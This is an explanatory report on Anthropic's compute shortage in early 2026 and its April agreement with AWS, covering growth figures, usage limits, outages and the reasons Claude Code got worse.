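# Anthropic's compute shortage and its April 2026 agreement with Amazon Web Services

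## What compute is and how Anthropic worked with Amazon before 2026

Anthropic is an American company that develops large language models, AI systems that read and write text and computer code. According to Fortune (2026), it was founded in 2021 and is led by the siblings Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before offering shares to the public.

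Anthropic's models are called Claude. People use them through a chat application, through Claude Code (an agent that writes and edits software on a programmer's instructions), or by connecting their own programs to Claude and paying by the token, a unit of text that is usually part of a word. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud division, which owns data centres and rents out the computers in them. In early 2026 demand for Claude outran the computing capacity Anthropic had secured, and on 20 April Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years. What that capacity consists of and how long it takes to build help explain why Anthropic signed a ten-year contract in response to a shortage customers were feeling that month.

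### Accelerators, training and inference

"Compute" is the industry's word for the chips that AI models run on, together with the buildings, power and networks that keep those chips working. The most important chips are accelerators, which are built for the arithmetic AI models need. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Claude runs on all of these and on GPUs from AMD. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the in-house software that Anthropic spent years building to decide which work goes to which chip. This software lets Anthropic use compute from several suppliers at once, which not every AI company can do easily.

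Companies like Anthropic use accelerators for training and inference. Training produces or improves a model. For a leading model, it can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months, according to *What is the AI compute crunch*, Scientific American's interview with the compute researcher Lennart Heim. Inference runs the finished model each time somebody asks it something.

Heim thinks the cost of inference went underreported for years, since training is usually seen as the expensive part. A bigger model takes more computation per answer, and the total grows with the number of users and how heavily each of them uses the model. In his example, ten times as many people using AI ten times as heavily need close to a hundred times the compute. Agents like Claude Code increase how much compute each person uses. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International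 Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, puts the energy use of video, reasoning and agentic tasks at up to hundreds or thousands of times that of a simple text query.

Training and inference use the same chips. Amazon designed its Trainium2 accelerator for training, but Anthropic uses it both to train Claude and to serve it to customers. A chip that is serving customers cannot be used to train the next model at the same time. Training runs around the clock and inference peaks when users are awake, so the company cannot avoid the conflict by training only at night.

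Heim prefers to divide compute into research and serving, because researchers also need chips to test ideas that never become a model. He mentioned reports that about 60% of compute went to research and development. Those reports were about AI companies in general, so they don't show how Anthropic divides its own compute. But they do suggest that a company short of capacity could free up a lot of it by slowing its research.

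The industry measures the size of a data centre by its electrical power, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. All chips need power, and developers often struggle to get enough of it. The number of chips is a poor basis for comparison because chips from different makers and generations do different amounts of work. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant, and the first five AI data centres of that size were due to come online in 2026 (Quartz, 2026). The April agreement covers up to 5 GW.

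The IEA estimates that a single rack of servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak in 2027 as 65 households. Gigawatts are an imperfect measure of compute because they only measure electricity use. Newer chips generally do more computation per watt, so two contracts for one gigawatt each can buy quite different amounts of compute.

### Why new capacity takes years

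Epoch AI, a research group that Heim co-founded, estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that customers spending less than about $30 million face roughly no wait, because they can rent hundreds or a few thousand GPUs from a cloud provider. Larger customers need more machines than they can rent, so somebody has to buy chips, put up buildings and find power for them. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait.

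The table below combines Epoch AI's estimates from 2025 with figures from the IEA. Some of the IEA figures come secondhand from a newsletter, *The IEA Weighs in*, and a summary in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, *New IEA Report Contrasts Energy Bottlenecks with Opportunities for AI*.

| Item | Estimated lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of GPUs | About half a year | Epoch AI |
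| High-end memory | 1–2 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Data centre for hundreds of thousands of GPUs | 1–2 years | Epoch AI |
| Data centre above 1 GW | 1–3 years | Epoch AI |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Transformers | 2–3 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Very large power plant | 2–3 years | Epoch AI |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |
| Gas turbines | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |
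| New grid connection, advanced economies | 4–8 years | Data Center Frontier |
| New grid infrastructure | 5–15 years | IEA |

Some of these numbers conflict, because a developer cannot finish a gas-fired power plant in two or three years if the turbine alone takes five. Epoch AI knew that large American plants had historically taken two to six years, but it chose the low end because it expected demand from AI to remove some of the old bottlenecks. The turbine bottleneck seems to have worsened instead. The IEA reports that orders jumped 70% in 2025, and the wait for a turbine is now longer than Epoch AI's figure for the whole plant.

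The estimate for data centres has held up better. Epoch AI's later *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that individual sites took, or were projected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW. The one-year figure was a projection by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for its own site, though xAI had built an earlier data centre with over 100,000 GPUs in 122 days. So a determined builder can shorten these waits, and can overlap them by ordering transformers during construction, but it still has to wait for whichever part arrives last.

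Heim says suppliers don't keep spare capacity because idle factories ruin them. According to him, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most of the world's advanced AI chips, would go bankrupt if it built a plant without customers and ran it below 80% of capacity. TSMC announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, but its customers were still asking for more. Turbine makers had seen a flat market for a decade before AI companies asked for multiples of their output. Memory makers want to expand but lack the clean rooms to do it. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators depend on, to last until at least the end of 2027.

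The compute an AI company has in a given month therefore depends mostly on orders placed a year or more earlier, based on a guess about demand.

### Run-rate revenue

Demand can double in less time than it takes to build a data centre. To show how fast they are growing, AI companies most often publish their run-rate revenue, which is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year.

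Suppose a company takes in $1 billion in January, $2 billion in February and $3 billion in March. Its revenue for the quarter is $6 billion, but its run-rate revenue, which is March's revenue multiplied by twelve, is $36 billion. The company has never taken in $36 billion in a year, and it will do so over the next twelve months only if sales average at least $3 billion a month.

In its April announcement, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives its actual revenue for the first quarter of 2026 as $4.73 billion, a rate of about $19 billion a year. The two figures can both be correct if sales in the weeks before the announcement were far above the quarter's average.

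The run rate is arguably the more useful of the two figures for judging capacity, because servers have to handle current demand rather than the quarter's average. It is still only a rough proxy, because people on Claude's free tier use compute without bringing in revenue, and a price rise would lift the run rate without adding load.

### Anthropic and Amazon from 2023

Anthropic and Amazon have worked together since 2023. By April 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025), and that total had not changed when the companies signed the new agreement a year later. AWS was by then Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner, though not its only source of compute. In April 2026, Anthropic again called AWS its primary provider and partner in the same post that announced more compute from Google and the chip company Broadcom.

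Amazon wanted a customer like Anthropic to help it sell and improve its own chips. Nvidia's GPUs cost up to $40,000 each, according to Fortune, and one data centre may need tens of thousands of them. Amazon therefore designs accelerators through a subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, which gives it more control and a competing product to offer AWS customers. Such chips are hard to sell unless highly demanding customers use them, as Anthropic did. Amazon says engineers from the two companies talk almost daily, and that lessons from training Claude feed into the design of later Trainium chips.

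Amazon also sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets AWS customers run models from several developers on Amazon's machines. A company already using AWS can therefore add Claude without buying hardware. More than 100,000 customers were running Claude this way by April 2026. The drug maker Pfizer uses it to search the roughly 20,000 documents that a single drug project generates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that all cloud marketplaces, including Bedrock, brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Bedrock helps Anthropic find customers, but it doesn't relieve a shortage of chips, because every request that arrives through it adds to the inference that accelerators must run.

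Amazon was thus Anthropic's investor, supplier and sales channel, and it also competes with Anthropic by developing its own AI products. The prospectus, as Forlini quotes it, calls the relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex". It warns that these suppliers could put their own need for compute first and could learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Prospectuses routinely list risks that may never occur, and this one does not accuse Amazon of doing either.

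The largest joint project before 2026 was Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips that AWS built mainly for Anthropic. AWS announced it in December 2024, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*, and had it running less than a year later. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the opening of an $11 billion campus in Indiana on 29 October 2025, with seven buildings and nearly 500,000 chips. Amazon gives the same number of chips but says the cluster is spread across multiple US data centres, with Indiana as one of the sites. Amazon also says the cluster provided more than five times the compute Anthropic had used to train its previous models.

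Chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly, and a slow connection leaves them idle. AWS therefore puts 16 Trainium2 chips in a server and joins four servers with high-speed links into a 64-chip unit it calls an UltraServer. A second network connects the UltraServers within and between buildings. Half a million chips make about 7,800 UltraServers.

Rainier began operating less than a year after its announcement, a much shorter interval than the lead times in the table. Companies can announce a project long after starting it, so this interval does not measure how long Rainier took to build.

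Amazon expected Claude to be running on more than one million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. In its announcement of 20 April 2026, Anthropic said it was using over one million of them to train and serve Claude. That figure counts all the Trainium2 chips Anthropic was using, including any outside Rainier, so it does not mean that Rainier had doubled in size in six months.

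## How demand for Claude outgrew capacity in early 2026

Anthropic could not meet demand for Claude in the spring of 2026, even with a million Trainium2 chips. Businesses were buying more tokens, consumers were installing the app in large numbers, and programmers were giving long tasks to agents. These groups overlap, since programmers' agents use much of what their employers buy.

### Business customers

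Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By 28 May, when Anthropic announced a new funding round, run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times its level five months earlier.

Actual revenue followed much the same pattern. The table uses figures from the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The first quarter's growth rate and the first two quarters' compute expenses are calculated from Sacra's totals.

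| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.73 billion | About 132% | About $3.4 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | About 144% | About $5.6 billion |
| Third | $16.96 billion | About 47% | $9.86 billion |

Anthropic had more revenue in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it had $4.59 billion. Second-quarter revenue works out to about $46 billion a year, close to the run rate from late May, so the run-rate figures don't seem to be based on just a few unusually good weeks.

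Anthropic's revenue rose 144% between the first and second quarters, while its spending on compute rose only about 64%. This would be expected if demand was growing faster than the supply of chips, but it does not prove it, because the spending includes training and research, and Anthropic may also have found ways to serve more customers per chip. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports more direct evidence from the prospectus, in which Anthropic acknowledged that it had at times sought more compute than cloud providers were willing to supply.

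Large customers accounted for most of the revenue. Anthropic said the number of businesses spending over $1 million a year rose from 500 to over 1,000 in early 2026. By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them had brought in at least $10 million.

Much of this growth came from existing customers. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much as a group.

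Anthropic's signed contracts were little help in predicting this growth or how many chips it would require. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based sales, and much of it carried no long-term commitment, so a customer could multiply its use of Claude without signing anything. At the end of June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had taken in over the previous three months.

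### Consumers and the Pentagon dispute

On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the Pentagon after refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use of Claude. The next day Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). It overtook ChatGPT, whose developer OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, values that deal at $200 million and describes a boycott of ChatGPT in response to it.

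Daily active users are a better guide to compute demand than download rankings, because someone who installs an app and never opens it uses no compute. The most widely repeated figure, over 11 million daily users, comes from the market intelligence firm Similarweb. Powered by AI's *Claude’s consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle* gives Similarweb's numbers for Claude's iOS and Android apps: around 4 million daily users at the start of the year, 5 million at the beginning of February and 11.3 million on 2 March. Some accounts put the starting figure at about 2 million, but Similarweb's reported increase of 183% implies about 4 million.

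Another measurement firm, Apptopia, reports in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) that Claude's daily users rose 167% from February to March and that monthly downloads nearly tripled to 7.4 million. Claude's share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps rose from roughly 4% to 10%. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise said that daily users had more than tripled since the start of 2026 and paid subscribers had doubled, according to Parallaxa's *Claude Surges Past ChatGPT in Downloads After Anthropic's Pentagon Standoff*.

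The dispute probably caused most of the jump, since use rose most sharply around the time the negotiations made the news. It was not the only cause, because Similarweb's count had already grown by a million in January, when Anthropic released an early version of Cowork, its agent for office work. In February, Anthropic also advertised during the Super Bowl, promising to keep Claude free of ads.

In its April announcement, Anthropic attributed much of the strain to consumers, saying that consumer growth "in particular" had hurt reliability and performance for people on its Free, Pro, Max and Team plans. It did not mention businesses that connect to Claude directly and pay by the token. Consumers can include heavy users such as programmers, because subscribers to Pro ($20 a month) and Max ($100 or $200) can use their allowance on Claude Code. A Max subscriber who programs all day may use much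 more computing capacity than thousands of people asking simple questions.

### Why agents use so many tokens

Claude Code reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue within six months of its public launch in 2025 and later passed $2.5 billion, according to Futurum Group. Because it is an agent, it uses more compute than its number of users would suggest.

Answering a question in a chat usually takes one call to the model, but an agent makes many calls to complete a task. To fix a bug, it might read some files, edit one, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, calling the model at each step. The model retains nothing between calls, so each time the agent's software has to send the instructions, the files the agent has read and everything it has done so far. This material, called the context, grows with every step.

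An example with round, invented numbers shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose a chat consists of a 500-token question and a 500-token answer, or 1,000 tokens in total. An agent fixing a bug starts with a context of 20,000 tokens and makes 40 calls. In each call it writes 500 tokens, and it then receives 1,500 tokens of file contents or test results, so the context grows by 2,000 tokens per call. The total input is:

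40 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 2,360,000 tokens

The agent also writes 20,000 tokens, which brings the total to 2.38 million, or about 2,400 times the chat's total. A task with 80 calls instead of 40 would use more than three times as many tokens, because the model reprocesses a longer history on the later calls.

Nearly all of those tokens are repeats, and Anthropic can avoid much of the work of reprocessing them by using prompt caching. This stores the results of processing the earlier part of the context and reuses them in the next call. If caching worked perfectly, the agent in the example would process or write only about 98,500 new tokens, roughly 100 times as many as the chat. But the stored results take up memory, so the true ratio for this task would lie between 100 and 2,400, which is similar to the IEA's estimate for the energy use of agentic tasks.

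People also run several agents at once. Someone chatting with Claude has to read each answer before asking the next question, which limits how much one person can use, but a programmer can leave several agents running unattended. Sacra describes an extreme case from September 2026, in which Anthropic had about 950 Claude agents search biological datasets for 21 hours. They used 210 million tokens, as many as 210,000 of the chats in the example would use.

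Most office workers used far less than this. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). So a company could give thousands of employees access to Claude and still use less of Anthropic's computing capacity than a much smaller team of programmers running agents all day.

### The daily peak

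Anthropic also said in its April announcement that service had suffered most "during peak hours", probably because Claude's heaviest users use it for work. Programmers mostly start agents while they are at their desks, and business software calls Claude when employees or customers are using the software.

The American working day also overlaps with Europe's. At 9 a.m. in San Francisco it is noon in New York and usually 5 p.m. in London, so people in all three cities may be using Claude at once. Eight hours later, most people in London are asleep and most offices in New York have closed. Demand from Asia offsets part of the drop, but a service with many American and European business customers will still be much busier at some hours than at others.

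Anthropic needs enough chips for its busiest hour because it cannot prepare answers in advance. Suppose serving customers takes 100,000 accelerators on average over a day, but 200,000 at the midday peak. A company with 150,000 accelerators would have 50% more than the average load requires and plenty to spare at 3 a.m., but at midday it would still have to slow its service or turn people away.

This also explains how a service can go from having spare capacity to being overloaded within weeks. If the busiest hour takes up 60% of capacity in January and use triples by the end of March, that hour then needs 180%. An hour that took up 20% in January needs only 60%, so people using Claude then don't notice a difference.

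Some work can be moved to off-peak hours. Anthropic charges less for batch processing, in which customers accept a delayed response, and users can schedule some agent tasks in advance. But people asking questions at work want answers right away, so session limits, which cap what a subscriber can use within five hours, were one of the few quick ways to reduce peak usage.

### What Amodei's 80-fold figure measured

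Dario Amodei gave the best-known explanation of the shortage on 6 May 2026 at Code with Claude, Anthropic's developer conference. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, he said that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter when expressed as an annual rate, and that this was the reason for its difficulties with compute. He said Anthropic had planned for anything from a little growth to tenfold growth.

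The transcript shows that tenfold growth was the top of the range. Many accounts shorten this to a plan for tenfold growth, and VentureBeat quotes Amodei describing it that way in a conversation with Ami Vora, Anthropic's chief product officer.

Amodei's 80-fold figure is an annualised rate, which assumes that one quarter's growth continues for four quarters. Something that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), so he was describing a quarter in which revenue and usage roughly tripled. The run-rate figures are consistent with this. Tripling the $9 billion from the end of 2025 gives $27 billion, which lies between the figures for March and April.

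At the end of March, demand was about 1.7 times what Anthropic's most optimistic plan allowed for, a smaller gap than "80 instead of 10" suggests. Those figures are annual rates, and over one quarter they amount to about threefold and 1.8-fold growth. The gap was still a serious problem because Anthropic's service has to handle a daily peak, and it would be worse if the company had bought only enough compute for the middle of its range.

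Planning for tenfold growth was in line with the company's history. Its run rate had grown about tenfold in each of the two previous years, from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December and $9 billion a year later. In February 2026, Amodei was still using tenfold growth as his starting point when he explained how much compute to order (Fortune, 2026).

The table compares the actual run rate with steady tenfold growth over 2026. The March figure is three times the figure for the end of 2025, in line with Amodei's remark. The October figure is Sacra's estimate.

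| End of month | Steady tenfold growth | Actual run rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $16 billion | About $27 billion | 1.7 |
| May | $23 billion | $47 billion | 2.0 |
| October | $61 billion | About $80 billion | 1.3 |

At a steady tenfold annual pace, Anthropic would have reached a run rate of $47 billion in mid-September. It got there by late May, about three and a half months early. By October much of the gap had closed, and growth for the whole year was on course to end near the top of the planned range or somewhat above it. Anthropic had therefore forecast the year's growth fairly well, but had not expected so much of it to come in the spring. Data centres take a year or more to build, so the company could not simply bring its orders forward by a few months.

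Amodei's explanation is flattering, since it attributes the outages to Claude's popularity. The revenue figures in the prospectus support the growth he described. But cloud providers refused to supply all the compute Anthropic wanted, which suggests that the company's forecasts were only part of the problem.

### How much of the growth was use

Amodei gave a single figure for revenue and usage, although the two can grow at different rates.

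When prices fall, revenue grows more slowly than use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, raises the possibility that demand was nearing saturation by then. The price cuts explain only a small part of the slowdown, so they don't rule this out.

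Revenue per token also depends on the model. In autumn 2026 Anthropic charged $10 for a million output tokens from Sonnet 5.5, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $50 from Fable 5.1. Larger models generally take more computation per token, so revenue may follow the load on Anthropic's chips more closely than it follows the number of tokens.

The mix of models also changes quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of revenue comes from models no more than six months old. One of them, Opus 5.5, cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If the saving comes from using fewer tokens, each task also puts less load on the chips, but if Anthropic only lowered the price per token, the load stays the same and revenue per task falls.

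Subscriptions further weaken the link between usage and revenue. They brought in 21% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and a subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether they ask Claude ten questions or use it to write software all week, up to the plan's limits. Many of the new users were on the free tier or a flat fee, so the surge after the Pentagon dispute could add a lot of load but little revenue.

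The direct measures of use are rougher. Daily users of the app about tripled in early 2026, which happens to match the growth in revenue, but counts of app users leave out businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Somebody who asks one question also counts the same as somebody who runs agents all day. Amodei's remark is the best evidence that total use grew about as fast as revenue, but he did not say whether he was counting tokens, requests or something else.

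Revenue and usage also understate demand because they leave out requests that Anthropic failed to serve. A programmer who reached a session limit and then waited or switched to a competitor wanted to use Claude more than either figure shows.

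## How Anthropic limited use and when the limits were lifted

Anthropic already capped usage for people who use Claude for free or pay a flat monthly fee, so when capacity ran short in March 2026, it could reduce the load on its chips within days by tightening those caps. Businesses that pay by the token instead have rate limits on how many tokens they can send and receive per minute.

### Five-hour and weekly limits

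Paid plans have a session limit and a weekly limit, according to Anthropic's help pages. A session starts when the subscriber sends a first message, and the full allowance returns five hours later. A subscriber who starts at 9:00 and uses up the allowance by 11:30 must wait until 14:00. The weekly limit resets at a fixed time that Anthropic assigns to each account. The chat application and Claude Code draw on the same allowance. A subscriber who reaches a limit can wait, move to a more expensive plan or buy usage credits.

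The allowance runs down faster in long conversations, with larger models and at higher effort settings, which make Claude reason for longer before it answers. Anthropic therefore can't easily state it as a number of messages. In 2025 it gave estimates in hours instead, in an email quoted in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, a thread on the forum Hacker News. Most subscribers to the $100 Max plan could expect 140–280 hours a week with Sonnet 4, but only 15–35 hours with the larger Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so subscribers could reach the top of the Sonnet range only by running several agents at once.

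The weekly limit caps a subscriber's total use, but it doesn't stop subscribers from all using Claude at the same time. The session limit does more to reduce the daily peak in demand, and Anthropic changed it first.

### The peak-hour change of 26 March

Anthropic began with an incentive to use Claude off-peak. From 13 to 28 March it doubled the five-hour allowance except from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). The extra use did not count towards weekly limits. The offer covered the Free, Pro, Max and Team plans, but not Enterprise.

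On 26 March, two days before the offer ended, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, announced on X that Free, Pro and Max users would now use up their session limits faster during those same six hours, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific on weekdays. Weekly limits stayed the same. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) quotes his estimate that about 7% of users would hit session limits they would not have hit before. He advised users to run token-intensive background jobs at other times.

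Pro subscribers were the most likely to be affected. PiunikaWeb reports that only around 2% of subscribers to the $200 Max plan would notice a difference. The 7% probably accounted for a much larger share of the load, since people who reach their limit are among the heaviest users on their plan.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how the change worked. Suppose a Pro subscriber in New York has a session allowance of 100 units, and an hour of programming with Claude normally uses 20. She works from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. Before the change, her first 100 units last exactly five hours, until the allowance resets at 2 p.m. She uses 80 more in the afternoon and never has to stop.

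If an hour of the same work instead uses 30 units at peak times (8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York), her allowance runs out after three hours and twenty minutes, at 12:20 p.m., and she has to wait until 2 p.m. The peak is over by then, so the afternoon goes as before. She loses an hour and forty minutes of work with Claude in the middle of the day. If her weekly allowance still runs down at the normal rate, she has about 33 units left over from that day to use in the evening.

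She could also avoid part of the penalty. A session starts with the first message, so if she sends a short one at 7 a.m., her allowance resets at noon, before the morning's work has used it up. Her second allowance then runs out at 4 p.m. and resets at 5 p.m., so she loses one hour instead of an hour and forty minutes.

The change therefore moved work to other hours more than it reduced the weekly total. The AI Economy's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) compares the change to a utility asking residents to save power to avoid a blackout. Many subscribers objected to how they found out about the reduction. Anthropic had advertised the temporary increase through Claude's official account on X, but left an engineer to announce the reduction after several days of complaints that limits were running out early.

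### Third-party agents and changes to plans

The next restriction covered agents built by other developers. Some subscribers were using their flat-rate plans to run OpenClaw, an agent that can browse the web, manage a calendar and answer messages without supervision. On 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would no longer cover such tools. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that people could still run OpenClaw on Claude, but had to pay by the token or buy extra usage.

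The Next Web (2026) estimates that an OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens at Anthropic's list prices. The most expensive Max plan costs $200 a month, so one day of such use would be worth 5 to 25 months of subscription fees. List prices include a profit margin, so Anthropic's costs would be lower, and few agents use that many tokens every day. Cherny gave capacity as a reason for the change, saying that Anthropic was prioritising customers who used its own products. The change also protected Anthropic's margins and gave people a reason to choose Claude Code over a rival tool, so it would have made commercial sense even if Anthropic had had spare chips.

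Later in April, some visitors to Anthropic's pricing page saw that the $20 Pro plan no longer included Claude Code. Anthropic's head of growth called this a test on about 2% of new sign-ups and said usage had changed fundamentally since the company designed its plans (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*). Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes a Pro subscriber who lost Claude Code days after signing up. Anthropic had also reportedly moved business customers towards paying for what they used, which one analyst thought could triple the heaviest users' bills.

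### Outages

Customers also lost access when Claude failed. On its status page, Anthropic (2026) reported 98.89% uptime for claude.ai, its chat site, over the 90 days to 31 March. The remaining 1.11% equals about 24 hours without service. The table adds figures that Anthropic gave in June and August. "API" is the connection through which customers' own software reaches Claude.

| 90 days ending in 2026 | claude.ai | API | Claude Code |
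|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 98.89% | 99.04% | 99.27% |
| 10 June | 98.82% | 99.17% | 99.02% |
| 26 August | 99.36% | 99.46% | 99.38% |

These figures don't show how many of the outages were caused by Anthropic's chip shortage. The status page lists 24 incidents across 12 of the 15 days from 17 to 31 March, and several plainly had other causes. An update to the desktop app broke one feature. On three days people could not log in, a process that doesn't use accelerators.

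A network fault caused the longest disruption of Claude's main models in that fortnight, on 26 and 27 March. A reliability engineer at Anthropic explained on Hacker News, in the discussion under timpera's *Claude loses its >99% uptime in Q1 2026* (2026), that a slow network had interfered with communication between parts of the system that serves Claude. Engineers fixed the problem by moving the work to healthy machines.

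When someone then asked him whether Anthropic often hit its capacity, he didn't answer directly, but he said growth was the general trend behind the outages. Engineers normally have time to redesign a system before traffic outgrows it, but at Anthropic they sometimes had to do it while customers were using the system. Rapid growth can therefore cause an outage even when there are enough chips, because the software around them fails first.

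Heavy traffic may have contributed to some of the incidents. Nine of the 24 began during weekday peak hours, which made up less than a fifth of the fortnight. This is weak evidence, because engineers may also release more changes and notice more problems during working hours. On 17 March, Claude failed for several hours for free users only. This would be expected if Anthropic was short of chips and served paying customers first, but the log doesn't include a cause.

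Reliability improved in the summer. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) counts 49 incidents in April, 54 in July, 26 in August and 13 in September. But the incidents stayed open for longer, with at least one open for 5% of the hours in August and 16% in September. Both measures include minor faults.

### Why Claude Code got worse

Many programmers complained in March and April that Claude Code itself had become worse. A senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called it unusable for complex engineering. Some people suspected that Anthropic was secretly running a weaker model to save compute.

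On 23 April Anthropic gave a different explanation in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, blaming three changes to the software around the models.

| In effect | What changed | Complaints it explains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program look frozen | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
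| 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools; limits draining too fast |
| 16 to 20 April | Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer | Worse code |

The second error affected usage limits because it interfered with prompt caching. Anthropic deletes a conversation's stored results after a period of inactivity to make room for other users. When somebody returns to a long conversation after a break, Claude therefore has to process all of it again for the first message. Engineers wanted to reduce that processing by removing old reasoning once, but the bug also removed reasoning on every later turn. This kept changing the text that the stored results were supposed to match, so Claude had to reprocess much of the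 conversation repeatedly.

Anthropic thinks this bug is why some subscribers saw their limits drain unexpectedly fast. The bug can't explain all of the complaints, because some came before 26 March. PiunikaWeb had reported before then that Max subscribers saw their usage jump from 52% to 91% within minutes. Shihipar suspected that the most extreme cases involved cache misses, which can also happen without the bug when somebody resumes a long conversation. Other subscribers may have noticed the peak-hour change before Anthropic announced it.

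The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's account and concluded that the complaints were justified but that the models were not the cause. Anthropic said the errors had not affected customers who used Claude through the API. In a 2025 statement that Willison quotes, the company said it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

Gergely was more suspicious, pointing out that a weaker Claude Code conveniently used less compute. Saving compute is a plausible motive for two of the changes, since less reasoning and shorter answers both use fewer tokens, and Anthropic itself said that medium effort helped subscribers get more out of their limits. But it would be a poor explanation for the caching bug, which made Anthropic's chips do more work. Users could also see the lower effort setting and change it back. Anthropic can therefore truthfully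 say that it did not secretly degrade its models, although it did choose a default that gave somewhat worse answers and used fewer tokens.

It is hard to say how much worse Claude Code became. Anthropic found that the instruction to write less caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. An older model, Opus 4.1, did so in 51%, so the tests don't show that Claude got worse in the spring.

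The post did not explain the outages or the peak-hour limits, and some subscribers said Claude Code was still barely usable after the fixes. Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reports that users of the new Opus 4.7 also complained about higher token costs. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on the day it published the post. In a statement to Fortune around the same time, it again acknowledged the strain on its infrastructure but still attributed Claude Code's decline to the technical errors.

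### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic also offered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected large firms. The company said it limited access for safety, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that a general release could help attackers.

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic did not have the compute to offer Mythos more widely. Mythos was larger and more expensive than earlier models, and Anthropic was already rationing the models it had. OpenAI's revenue chief encouraged the suspicion when he or she wrote in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough compute. OpenAI was competing for the same customers, and the memo is not evidence of why Anthropic restricted Mythos.

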